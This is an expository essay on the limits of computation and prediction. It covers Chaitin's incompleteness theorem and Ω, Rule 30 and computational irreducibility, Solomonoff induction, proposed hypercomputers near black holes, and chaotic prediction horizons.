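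According to *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015), L is at most roughly 100,000 for the usual systems and the most natural programming languages. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses 5,000 for ZFC as an illustration. That figure is plausible, since the instruction table of the 215-state machine that searches ZF's proofs for a contradiction fits into about 4,200 bits. The result of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity above 900,000, but ZFC cannot prove that it exceeds even 100,000.

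Nearly every long string supplies an unprovable truth of this kind, so such truths are much more common than Gödel's original examples might suggest. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) explains that an algorithm can compute a suitable L from a description of the system, but no algorithm can then produce, for every system, a string whose complexity exceeds L. Such an algorithm, together with the description of the system, would be a short program for the string. A long run of coin tosses will almost certainly produce such a string, but the system cannot prove that it has.

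We could add an axiom stating that the complexity of our million tosses is above 900,000 bits, which would almost certainly be true. The new system proves this immediately, but its axioms now contain the tosses, so the system is about a million bits larger and its bound rises by at most about a million.

A larger mind can therefore have a higher bound, but it still has one if its reasoning is algorithmic. If an AI's program and stored numbers fill a terabyte, it receives no further input, and it never asserts a falsehood, then it cannot prove that any particular file's shortest description is much longer than a terabyte, even though this is true of nearly all two-terabyte files of random noise.

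### The number Ω

Chaitin also defined a single number, Ω, that contains the answer to every halting question. Its definition requires a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, so that a computer reading a program bit by bit can detect where the program ends. Ω is the probability that such a computer receives a program that eventually halts when each bit is chosen by a coin toss. Each halting program of k bits contributes 1/2ᵏ, so if the only halting programs had 2, 3 and 5 bits, Ω would be 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32, or 13/32.

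The first n binary digits of Ω would be enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt. One would run all programs in parallel and add up the contributions of those that halt, until the total reached the number formed by those n digits. After that, no other program of up to n bits could halt, because it would add at least 1/2ⁿ and push the total above Ω. In a suitable language, a few hundred digits would be enough to settle Goldbach's conjecture, because the table of the 25-state machine that tests it fits into about 330 bits, but the computation would take an impractically long time.

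The digits of Ω are also incompressible, up to a constant. If a program much shorter than n bits could print the first n digits, a slightly longer program could use them to find every output of programs up to n bits long, and then print a string not among them. That string would have complexity above n but a program shorter than n bits, which is a contradiction. Chaitin concluded that a sound formal system can determine only finitely many digits of Ω, at most about as many as there are bits in its own description. In 2000 Robert Solovay constructed a programming language for which ZFC, if sound, cannot determine a single digit of Ω.

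### Objections to Chaitin's interpretation

Chaitin took his theorem to show that formal systems are incomplete because they contain a limited amount of information. He compared trying to prove a theorem that contains more information than the axioms to getting twenty pounds of theorem out of ten pounds of axioms.

As the logician Torkel Franzén objected, simple axioms can prove complicated theorems. Basic arithmetic proves "n = n" for every number n, and when n is a random number with a million digits, that theorem contains far more information than the axioms. Chaitin's proof limits only what a system can prove about complexity, not how complex its theorems can be.

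Michiel van Lambalgen argued in 1989 that the complexity of a set of axioms is a poor measure of what follows from them, and Panu Raatikainen developed the point in 1998. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), Raatikainen's main argument is that L depends heavily on the choice of programming language. A suitable choice can make L very small or very large for the same system. It can also give Peano arithmetic and ZF the same L, although ZF proves much more, so L cannot measure the strength of a system.

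Cristian Calude and Helmut Jürgensen defended part of Chaitin's idea in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* by subtracting a sentence's length from its complexity. "n = n" then scores low even when n is random, because the sentence is longer than its shortest description. They prove that no system has theorems that score much higher than the system itself. This answers Franzén's example. But the statement that ZF is consistent is short and also scores low, and ZF cannot prove it, so complexity is at most one source of incompleteness among several. The objections do not affect Chaitin's theorem, which still gives every formal system a bound in every programming language.

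### Rule 30

In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that their outcome cannot be found substantially faster than by running them. His standard examples are elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At each step, every cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

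For the combinations 111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010, 001 and 000, Rule 30 gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and 00011110 is 30 in binary. Put differently, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value if the cell or its right neighbour is 1, and otherwise copies its left neighbour. Starting from a single 1, the first rows are

1
111
11001
1101111
110010001

The left edge of Rule 30's pattern soon shows some regularity, but the centre column, which starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, looks random. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that 500,025,038 of the column's first billion digits are 1s and that he found no significant departure from randomness in any statistical test he tried. By Kolmogorov's measure, those digits are nearly as simple as a billion-digit string can be, because a program of a few lines prints them. But the obvious way to find the nth digit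 is to compute all the rows above it, which takes about n² cell updates, or 10¹⁸ for the billionth digit.

Some rules very similar to Rule 30 have shortcuts. Under Rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s. The nth value in the column next to the centre depends only on whether n, written in binary, ends in an odd or even number of zeros. For n = 1 billion, checking this requires at most 30 digits. The two rules differ by a single product. If p, q and r are the values of the left, middle and right cells, Rule 150 computes p + q + r and Rule 30 computes p + q + r + qr, in each case keeping only whether the result is odd or even.

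A rule with a product in its formula can still have the shortcut. Rule 22, which makes a cell 1 when exactly one of the three cells is 1, has such a product. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves a formula for the number of 1s in each row of Rule 22. The formula gives 64 for row 1,000 without computing any row.

In 2019, Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about Rule 30's centre column: whether it ever becomes periodic, whether 0 and 1 are equally frequent in the long run, and whether finding the nth digit always takes effort at least proportional to n. All three are still open. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) notes that even a method that finds the nth digit in substantially fewer than n² updates would be of interest.

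Most of the progress concerns the first question. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that at most one column can become periodic. Any two neighbouring columns in Rule 30 determine the column to their left, so two periodic neighbours would make everything to their left periodic, which is impossible when the pattern starts from a single 1. A similar argument covers columns further apart. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that no column ever settles on a constant value if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of 1s. Nobody has ruled out a column that eventually alternates between 0 and 1.

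*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) gives the most direct evidence against a formula like Rule 150's for Rule 30's centre column. A device with only a handful of internal states can compute Rule 150's formula by reading the binary digits of n from last to first. Any such device for Rule 30's centre column would need at least 8,191 states. This excludes the simplest shortcuts, but an algorithm with unlimited memory could still be fast.

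### What counts as a shortcut

Wolfram's original definition, that the only way to reach step n is through all the earlier steps, is too loose to prove anything about. For any single n, a program that just prints the nth row is as fast as possible, so the definition has to concern one program that works for every n. It also cannot require exactly the same intermediate rows, because a program could compute slightly altered rows and convert the last one at the end without taking a shortcut.

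Zwirn and Delahaye give an exact definition of irreducibility. Roughly, a process is irreducible if every program that finds the nth state for all n must produce, along the way, data from which a fixed routine can quickly recover each earlier state in turn. "Quickly" means in much less time than the most efficient step-by-step simulation takes per step. They prove that no program for such a process beats that simulation by more than a constant factor. They also tried defining irreducibility through Kolmogorov complexity, but rejected the idea because complex rows can be easy to compute. For example, a rule that adds a 1 at each end of the row produces an nth row as complex as the number n, yet anyone can write that row down directly.

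A remaining difficulty is that irreducibility may depend on how one represents a problem, a possibility that *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) mentions.

Zwirn and Delahaye list six candidates for irreducible processes, including Rule 30 and Rule 110, but do not prove that any particular process is irreducible. At least two of the six have shortcuts. One is the function 2ⁿ written in decimal, but repeated squaring reaches 2¹⁰⁰⁰ with about ten squarings and a few doublings, skipping most of the smaller powers. Another is the nth prime, but number theorists can count the primes below a given number without listing them. Wolfram himself gives a similar warning about π. Until the 1990s, people assumed that finding a digit of π required all the digits before it, but in 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to compute one on its own. Failure to find a shortcut is therefore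 weak evidence that none exists, particularly for a system that few mathematicians have studied.

### What the theorems establish

There is no shortcut that works for every program. The proof is the halting argument with a time limit added.

1. Suppose a program F can determine, for any program P, any input and any number t, whether P outputs 1 within t steps, and that F always needs far fewer than t steps to do so.
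2. Write a program D that takes the text of a program P and a number t. D uses F to find out whether P, given that same text and t, outputs 1 within t steps. If so, D outputs 0, and if not, it outputs 1.
3. Because F is so fast, D finishes within t steps when t is large.
4. Now give D its own text and a large t. Whatever F predicts, D does the opposite within the time limit, so F is wrong.

In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a precise result of this kind, the time hierarchy theorem. It implies that some problems can be solved in about n² × (log n)² steps but not in n². The theorem guarantees that some computations have no large shortcut, but its examples are artificial, and it does not apply to Rule 30.

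More is known about Rule 110. Under this rule, a 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can imitate any Turing machine when the machine and its tape are encoded in the starting row. His original construction seemed to need exponentially many steps, but Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that the number of steps only has to grow like a power of the machine's running time (Cook 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). A shortcut as good as Rule 150's that worked for every starting row would predict the result of any Turing machine in far less time than the machine takes, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out.

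*Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) reports that Neary and Woods also showed that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be easily translated into it. If a vast number of processors working in parallel could predict Rule 110 in time that grew only like a power of the logarithm of the input's size, they could do the same for every problem in P. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has disproved it.

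*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) concludes that computing a cell of Rule 110 requires simulating every step "without shortcuts". P-completeness does not show this, because a P-complete process can have a very large shortcut. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* constructs cellular automata that take n² steps, n³ steps or more to imitate n steps of a Turing machine. Predicting them is P-complete, but when the starting row encodes a machine, running that machine directly saves almost all the work. The theorems about Rule 110 also concern arbitrary starting rows, so they set no lower limit on the work needed for any one row.

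### Predicting less

In 2004, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested whether complex rules become predictable when one ignores some of the detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they divide the row into blocks of N cells, replace each block with a single value, and look only at every Nth row. The method succeeds if there is a new rule for which simplifying a row and then applying the new rule once always gives exactly the same result as running the original rule for N steps and then simplifying.

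The cellular automaton Rule 146 produces seemingly random patterns. If its cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow Rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 one step earlier. Runs of 1s therefore shrink from both ends, so it is possible to predict when a large run will disappear, although the fine detail still looks random.

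Israeli and Goldenfeld simplified 240 of the 256 rules in this way. They failed with Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their symmetric equivalents, and did not know whether the cause was a lack of computing power or something deeper.

The figure of 240 makes prediction look easier than it is, because it includes rules that were already simple and complex rules whose simplified versions are still complex. Rule 110 is among the 240 partly because the block 01010 never appears after the starting row. Counting that block as 1 and every other block as 0 gives a row of zeros for ever, which is a correct prediction but tells us almost nothing. Israeli and Goldenfeld also call Rule 110 irreducible because it can imitate any Turing machine, but that alone does not show that it is irreducible by Zwirn and Delahaye's definition. Rule 146 is a better example, though nobody has proved it irreducible either.

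Finding such simplifications is hard because the number of ways to assign a value to each block grows enormously with block size. Trying them all for blocks of seven cells, at one per millisecond, would take about 10²⁸ years. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched all blocks of up to seven cells on an ordinary laptop by abandoning each partial assignment as soon as it led to a contradiction. They found 56 new simplifications, all with blocks of five or six cells, but could not prove that none remain at larger sizes.

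Zwirn and Delahaye suggest that if the process leading from neurons to consciousness were irreducible, nobody could understand consciousness, because understanding a process means being able to anticipate its result. Rule 146 gives a reason to doubt this, because we can understand how its large structures behave without following every cell. Even Rule 30 may be predictable in this weaker sense. If its starting row is random, 0 and 1 are provably equally frequent in every column, and the first billion digits of the center column suggest the same for a start with a single 1.

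### What a faster computer gains

Irreducibility limits how much can be predicted with a given amount of computation. If computing the nth digit of Rule 30's centre column takes n² updates, a computer a million times faster can reach a digit a thousand times further down in the same time. A computer can also predict an irreducible process by simulating it, but only if it computes faster than the process does. A superhuman AI would have the extra speed, and it might find a shortcut for Rule 30 if one exists.

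A faster computer does not make a string more compressible. If the shortest program for a string s is a million bits long, storing s takes about a million bits of memory. Speed does help in searching for shorter programs, but no computer can tell in general when to stop searching, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print s. An oracle for the halting problem would remove that obstacle and make K(s), the length of the shortest program, computable, but it would not make K(s) any smaller. The obstacle is therefore a limit on computability, and it applies to any AI that reasons by algorithm.

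### Finding the best theory of the data

We can think of a theory as a program that outputs the data it explains, and of the best theory as the shortest such program. No algorithm can find the best theory of arbitrary data, because the length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is uncomputable.

Solomonoff proposed a way to predict the next digit of a sequence using every program that reproduces the data so far. Each program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and the probability of a digit is proportional to the total weight of the programs that predict it. He later proved that this method learns any pattern a computer could generate, even if the pattern includes chance. If the true law is a program of 1,000 bits, the squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to less than about 350 on average, however many predictions are made. But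 nobody can carry out the method, because no procedure can always determine whether a program will eventually reproduce the data.

Every method that a computer can carry out has a worse guarantee. For any program that predicts the next digit of a binary sequence, there is a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the prediction. The predictor is wrong every time, although the sequence follows an exact rule whose program is only slightly longer than the predictor. A predictor with more information built into it could learn that sequence, but another sequence would defeat it.

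Scientists do not need a method that works on arbitrary data, or to know that a theory is the best possible. Newton's laws replaced long tables of planetary positions with a few equations, and astronomers could use them without proving that no shorter theory existed. Anyone can check that one theory is shorter than another and that both fit the data. A useful theory must also give predictions in a reasonable time. When programs must finish within a fixed number of steps, the search for the shortest one that fits the data is computable, though often extremely slow.

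Suppose somebody gives a scientist the first billion digits of Rule 30's centre column without saying where they came from. The digits would pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, and Wolfram reports that he failed to find a neural network that could predict them. But a program that tried all 256 elementary rules, each starting from a single 1, would quickly find that Rule 30 and its mirror image, Rule 86, both produce the digits. The scientist could then predict the next digit, but would not have proved that no shorter program prints the first billion.

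## Whether any physical machine could compute more than a Turing machine

The halting theorem applies to Turing machines, and the Church–Turing thesis extends it to anything a person could work out by following rules. Neither excludes a physical device that could solve the halting problem. If the laws of physics allowed such a device, the limits on computability, including those on S(n) and Kolmogorov complexity, would still apply to ordinary computers and any AI that ran only on them, but not to every mind in our universe.

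### From human clerks to physical processes

Turing's 1936 argument was about human clerks, then called "computers", who calculated with pencil and paper. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Turing assumed a clerk can recognise only finitely many symbols, takes in a limited number of them at a glance and has finitely many relevant states of mind. From these assumptions he argued that a Turing machine can do the work of any such clerk. His argument does not address what other physical systems, such as lasers or black holes, can compute.

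People often cite the agreement between the many definitions of computability as evidence that no machine can compute more than a Turing machine. The philosopher Jack Copeland's encyclopedia entry treats this as a fallacy, because the definitions were all attempts to capture calculation by rule. Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, reads the history differently, quoting a 1947 lecture in which Turing called "rule of thumb" processes and machine processes synonymous. But even if Turing believed that no machine can compute more than a clerk following rules, his argument was about clerks and did not prove this.

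The physical Church–Turing thesis, which covers lasers and black holes, comes in more than one version. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, defends a modest one, which covers only physical systems that compute. He counts a process as computing if a finite observer can use it to obtain the values of a function, a test quoted in the blog post *On Computation* (2013). The bold version covers every physical system, including those that don't compute, such as orbiting planets. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, state it as the claim that a Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy.

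Randomness shows why the difference matters. There are only countably many programs, so an endless series of truly random coin tosses will almost certainly not match the output of any of them. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that the bold thesis is false if the universe allows genuine randomness and unlimited memory. Copeland thinks a computer with a random element would refute the modest thesis, but Shagrir denies that such a computer computes the sequence it produces. Shagrir's view seems right if the question is what somebody could find out, because the tosses do not answer any question anyone could have asked beforehand.

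Copeland and Shagrir add a "super-bold" version, according to which a Turing machine can also answer every question about a system's behaviour, such as whether the solar system will stay stable for ever. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory would refute this version, since no algorithm can determine in general whether such a computer will halt. A computer with b bits of memory, however, has at most 2ᵇ states, so within 2ᵇ steps it either halts or repeats a state and loops. If the universe cannot supply unlimited memory, predicting whether a real computer will halt is therefore limited by resources, not by computability.

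The modest version matters most for what a knower could learn. Hypercomputers, machines that compute more than a Turing machine, are meant as counterexamples to this version.

### Gandy's and Deutsch's arguments

The logician Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, published the best-known argument for a physical limit in 1980. He considered devices that work in separate steps and have many parts acting at once. He assumed that the parts have a minimum size and come in a limited number of types, and that signals have a maximum speed. In one step, therefore, only its immediate surroundings can affect a part, and these contain a limited number of other parts. Only finitely many such surroundings are possible, so a finite table can list what each one leads to. A Turing machine can use the table to work out the next state of the whole device, one region at a time.

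Gandy's conclusion depends on physics as well as logic. He pointed out that a machine in a Newtonian universe could escape the limit by using rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed. His argument also does not cover devices that vary continuously, and Copeland's entry argues that it misses some step-by-step devices that exploit curved spacetime. Still, it partly answers Dresner's (2008) question of why a notion drawn from human clerks should fit physical machines so well. Clerks and machines both handle a limited amount of information in a limited region at each step.

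In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed, as a principle of physics, that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. A Turing machine works with separate symbols, so it cannot exactly reproduce a system that varies continuously. Deutsch instead described a universal quantum computer and claimed, without proof, that it could perform these simulations.

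Quantum computers do not compute any function that Turing machines cannot. The state of a quantum computer with n qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, is a list of 2ⁿ numbers, and each operation changes the list by multiplication and addition. An ordinary computer can therefore follow the list as accurately as necessary and calculate the probability of every result. This may take far longer, since 50 qubits already require about a million billion numbers. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, note that most researchers expect quantum computers to have a real speed advantage, although nobody has proved it. The equivalence holds for quantum computers as they are now designed, but it does not prove that every quantum process is computable.

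### Machines that accelerate

The simplest imaginary hypercomputer does each step in half the time of the one before. If the first step takes one second, the second takes half a second and the third a quarter, so the machine completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. To find out whether a given Turing machine halts, it writes 0 on an answer square and then simulates the Turing machine. If the Turing machine halts, the accelerating machine changes the 0 to a 1. Otherwise it leaves the 0 in place. After two seconds the square holds the right answer.

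Müller argues that such a machine is impossible even in principle. Suppose it calculates the digits of π and writes each one in the same square, replacing the digit before it. After two seconds the square should hold the final digit of π, but π has no final digit. The contradiction does not arise if the machine's description leaves the square's final contents open, but Müller objects that the machine then has no output.

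This objection seems too strong for the halting problem, because the answer square changes at most once. We can add the rule that a square keeps its last symbol once changes stop. This rule determines the answer to the halting problem but leaves the π machine's square undetermined. Müller replies that a final 0 would have to be the effect of infinitely many steps. But the 0 is there because the machine wrote it at the start and nothing replaced it.

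The machine fails for physical reasons instead. By about the sixtieth step, light would have time to cross only the width of an atom. The parts would have to keep shrinking, soon to far below the size of atoms, for signals to pass between them in time. E. B. Davies described a machine of this kind in 2001 for a Newtonian universe in which matter is endlessly divisible, but our universe does not seem to be like that.

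### Devices with infinite precision

In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann proposed neural networks that compute with real numbers. Each network takes an ordinary finite string as input, and its nodes multiply the numbers they receive by fixed weights, add them up and pass on the results. If all the weights are fractions, the network can do only what a Turing machine can. But a weight may be any real number, such as one whose nth digit is 1 if the nth Turing machine halts and 0 if it does not. A network with that weight could extract the digits one by one and so solve the halting problem.

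The logician Martin Davis objected in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004) that somebody has already put the answers to the halting problem in the weight, and the network merely reads them. In *Precision and Turing-computability* (2002), Davis quotes a defence by José Félix Costa, who says that the inputs are finite and that he does not claim anyone could build the device. Costa instead stresses that the problems these networks solve in polynomial time are exactly those that an ordinary computer could solve in polynomial time if it received a suitable short hint for each length of input. But this result supports Davis's point, because the hints may be uncomputable and the weights supply them.

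Reading the weight precisely is also difficult. Chaitin's number Ω, which encodes the answers to all halting questions, lies between 0 and 1, so we can imagine a rod exactly Ω metres long. Settling Goldbach's conjecture would require measuring the rod to a few hundred binary digits, a precision of roughly 10⁻⁹⁹ metres. An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres wide, so a real rod has a well-defined length to only about 33 binary digits. If a network can use only the first 33 digits of its weight, an ordinary computer that stores those digits can do everything the network does.

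Davis's objection does not apply to every proposal. In his encyclopedia entry, Copeland describes cases with no uncomputable input. An accelerating machine, for example, starts from a finite program. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved in 1981 that the standard equation for waves in three dimensions can lead from a computable starting state to an uncomputable later one. Cubitt and his colleagues constructed materials whose spectral gap is uncomputable even when the interaction between particles is fully computable.

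None of these cases provides a usable device, though. The spectral gap result needs an infinite grid, and the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky doubted that the waves' complicated starting state would arise naturally. He added that physicists never measure more than a few decimal digits.

### Computers near black holes

In general relativity, two clocks can record different times between the same two events. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, named after the philosophers David Malament and Mark Hogarth, the difference can be infinite. Somebody on one path reaches a certain event after an hour, and by then a computer on another path has had an infinite time to run and send her signals. Copeland and Shagrir describe how the pair would solve the halting problem:

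1. The observer writes 0, for "never halts", and sends the computer a description of a Turing machine and its input.
2. The computer runs that machine. If the machine halts, the computer sends a signal. If not, it sends nothing.
3. If a signal reaches the observer, she changes the 0 to a 1.
4. After an hour by her clock, no more signals can come, and the number she has written is correct.

Such spacetimes are easy to construct on paper. One example by John Earman and John Norton, recounted in *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, starts with flat spacetime, removes a single point and stretches time without limit near the gap. Etesi and Németi (2002), in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, instead use a rotating black hole, which has an inner horizon as well as an outer one. The computer stays outside while the observer falls in. She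 reaches the inner horizon in a finite time, and by then signals from the computer's whole infinite future can have reached her.

Earman and Norton pointed out in 1993 that the signals might kill her, because light gains energy as it falls in and she receives an infinite future's worth of it in a finite time. The computer may also need unlimited memory, and therefore unlimited matter. István Németi and his colleagues have proposed solutions to both problems. In 2009 they wrote that such a computer was "not in conflict with presently accepted scientific principles" and that people might build one.

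Borsten and Kim give strong reasons to doubt this. Black holes slowly evaporate, so the computer can orbit one for ever only if something sustains the black hole, such as surrounding radiation at the same temperature. Very high-energy particles are extremely rare in that radiation, but over an infinite time the computer will almost surely meet one that destroys it. Its expected lifetime grows exponentially with the energy it can withstand, but remains finite. The same happens in anti-de Sitter space, a simpler kind of universe that also has the Malament–Hogarth property. Borsten and Kim add that, according to one proposed principle of quantum gravity, the inner horizon burns up anyone who tries to cross it.

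A finite gain in time, however large, does not help solve the halting problem. If a computer simulating a Turing machine breaks down after a trillion years without reporting a halt, we learn only that the Turing machine did not halt within a trillion years.

This case rests partly on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity, which Borsten and Kim need to exclude black holes that never evaporate. They also set aside observers made purely of information, who could travel as a beam of light and experience no time. But in flat spacetime even such an observer could skip only a finite wait, because the beam has to arrive at a definite time.

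### How anyone could know that the device was right

Suppose someone claims that a box solves the halting problem. Running a Turing machine can confirm the box's answer that it halts, but not an answer that it never halts. An ordinary program can also contain any finite list of answers, so no number of tests could prove that the box computes something uncomputable.

This argument alone would count equally against every law of physics, because no finite number of measurements proves one. People trust a law when it explains many things and survives tests that could have refuted it. We could test the box on open six-state machines and wait for mathematicians to prove the answers independently. A superhuman AI could find more proofs to check the box's answers against. If the box was never wrong, and a well-tested theory explained why it worked, it would be reasonable to trust it on harder cases.

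The proposed devices make such tests difficult. No measurement can distinguish a rod whose length is Ω metres from one whose length is a computable number with the same first 33 digits. With the black hole, if no signal arrives, it may be because the Turing machine never halts or because the computer running it has broken down. *Note on a reformulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* proves that in any Malament–Hogarth spacetime the state of the world at one time does not determine everything that happens later, so a stray signal could reach the observer from somewhere else. Since she cannot leave the black hole, nobody outside would ever learn her answer.

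An uncomputable process might also be useless for mathematics. The survey *Hypercomputation* distinguishes processes that people could use to get trustworthy mathematical results from those that could only help simulate other physical systems. If many rods shared the same uncomputable length, measuring one would help predict the others, but it would not settle any conjecture unless somebody knew what the length's digits meant.

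### What a halting oracle could not answer

Even with a perfect box, some problems would remain undecidable. Turing introduced machines with an oracle in 1939, without suggesting how to build one. The halting proof applies to them almost unchanged. If a program that consults the box could predict, for every such program, whether it halts, we could use it to build the self-contradicting program D as before.

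The question of whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2 illustrates what lies beyond the first box. For any number n, a search for such a pair above n halts exactly if one exists, so the box can determine whether there is one. A program could use the box to check each number in turn and halt if it found one with no such pair above it. There are infinitely many pairs exactly if this program never halts. The first box cannot determine whether every program that uses it halts, but a stronger box could.

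The stronger box has its own unanswerable questions, which a still stronger box could answer, and so on without end. Each statement about whole numbers can be settled at some finite level of this hierarchy. Settling them all would still leave the continuum hypothesis open, so no finite level can settle it. Philip Welch and others have worked out how high in the hierarchy different arrangements of Malament–Hogarth regions would reach, and some arrangements would go beyond every finite level.

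No device can answer every halting question about programs that can consult it. The proof makes no assumption about how the device works, so this logical limit applies equally to devices that use black holes, infinitely precise weights or undiscovered physics.

### Whether brains might do more

The philosopher John Searle inferred from the Church–Turing thesis that a digital computer can simulate the brain. Copeland points out that this does not follow, because the thesis is about people following rules, not everything that brains do. The bold physical thesis would support Searle's conclusion, but it is an empirical claim. Roger Penrose rejects it because he believes that brains produce some mathematical insights that no algorithm could.

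Gödel objected that Turing had ignored that the mind keeps developing, and he suggested that the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. Growth alone would not let a mind compute more than a Turing machine, whose tape can also fill up without limit. To do so, the mind would have to develop in a way that no program could reproduce.

Mathematical achievements are weak evidence that the human brain can compute more than a Turing machine. If a computer can check a proof, a program could have found it by listing all possible proofs in order. That would usually take far too long, but the physical Church–Turing thesis is not about speed. People also show no general ability to see whether machines halt. They needed programs and long proofs to work out which five-state machines halt, and they still don't know whether Antihydra, a six-state machine, does.

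Convincing evidence that the brain computes more than a Turing machine would have to come from physics or biology. Researchers would have to identify a process in the brain whose behaviour no computer can approximate, and show that it affects what people think. Showing that nerve cells work with continuous quantities would not be enough. Nerve cells are noisy, so the brain cannot use the later digits of a voltage, just as we cannot use the later digits of a rod's length.

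### How well supported the thesis is

Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody knows whether any version of the physical thesis is true. That is correct if knowing requires proof, but the evidence strongly favors the modest version. The known laws of physics almost always lead from computable conditions to computable results, and computers have simulated a huge range of physical systems. Every detailed proposal for a hypercomputer needs something infinite, such as memory, precision, speed or running time, and in each case some known feature of matter or radiation seems to prevent it.

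*Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) reports that some physicists have suggested adopting the Church–Turing thesis as an axiom, in the way that repeated failures to build perpetual motion machines led to the second law of thermodynamics. The comparison is reasonable, but people have tried to build far more perpetual motion machines than hypercomputers. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) notes that nobody has shown any hypercomputer to be physically realisable. It gives the Church–Turing thesis as the reason, which assumes the point in dispute. It also mentions the absence of any empirical evidence for such machines, which is a better argument.

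A new law of physics could overturn the modest physical Church–Turing thesis if its uncomputable effects were large enough to measure. Suppose a theory predicted that a certain kind of crystal glows within an hour if the Turing machine encoded in its structure eventually halts, and otherwise stays dark. Physicists could test crystals that encode five-state machines, whose behaviour is known, and then six-state machines that mathematicians have not yet settled. If the results kept matching proofs found only afterwards, and no ordinary mechanism could explain the match, the thesis would probably be false.

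## Chaos and the limits of prediction

Predicting a physical system requires knowing its present state as well as its laws. Even with perfect laws and unlimited computing power, a forecaster has to start from a measurement, and no measurement is exact. A system is chaotic if it follows fixed rules with no element of chance and stays within bounds, yet almost any small error in the starting measurement grows exponentially.

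A simple example is to double a number between 0 and 1, drop the whole-number part, and repeat. Starting from 0.3, the sequence goes 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. If the true starting number was 0.301, a forecast from 0.3 is off by 0.001 at first, by 0.002 after one step, and by about half the whole range after nine.

In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point and moves the others one place to the left. Someone who has measured ten binary digits of the starting number can therefore forecast about ten steps. The process is not computationally irreducible, because deleting the first n digits gives the nth state, so the forecast is limited by a lack of data rather than computing time.

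### The prediction horizon

An error that starts at size δ₀ grows, after a time t, to about δ₀ × e^(λt). The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which very small errors grow, and it is positive in a chaotic system. In the doubling example it is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, we can set the error equal to Δ and solve for t, which gives the prediction horizon:

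T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀).

If errors double every two days (λ ≈ 0.35 per day), measuring the initial state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about twenty days, because 1,000 is roughly ten doublings. Another thousandfold improvement adds only twenty more days. Extending the forecast by a year would require a measurement about 10⁵⁵ times more precise.

Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, note that the formula holds only while both errors are very small compared with the system's own variations. The review *Predictability* shows that errors in the laws also matter, because a slightly wrong constant in a chaotic model soon limits forecasts about as much as a starting error of the same size.

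The formula sets no fixed limit, since a precise enough measurement would reach any horizon.

### Lorenz's stronger claim

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a three-equation model of chaos to which the horizon formula applies. In 1969 he argued that the atmosphere is harder to predict than this model because its horizon "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". According to *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024), this is what Lorenz meant by the butterfly effect, although most people use the phrase for ordinary chaos.

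Errors in small atmospheric motions grow faster than errors in large ones. Lorenz noted that errors in the position and strength of large storm systems double about every three days, errors in single clouds faster, and errors in the eddies inside clouds faster still. Palmer illustrates how this limits forecasts with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and makes good forecasts for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes removes some error, but the remaining errors are in smaller motions and grow, say, twice as fast, so the improvement adds only three and a half days. Each further halving adds half as much as the one before. The total is 7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), which never exceeds 14 days.

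The theory of turbulence leads to the same conclusion. Valadão and colleagues explain that an error of size δ in a turbulent wind grows at a rate proportional to 1/δ². It follows that δ² increases by a constant amount c per unit of time, so the horizon is

T = (Δ² − δ₀²)/c.

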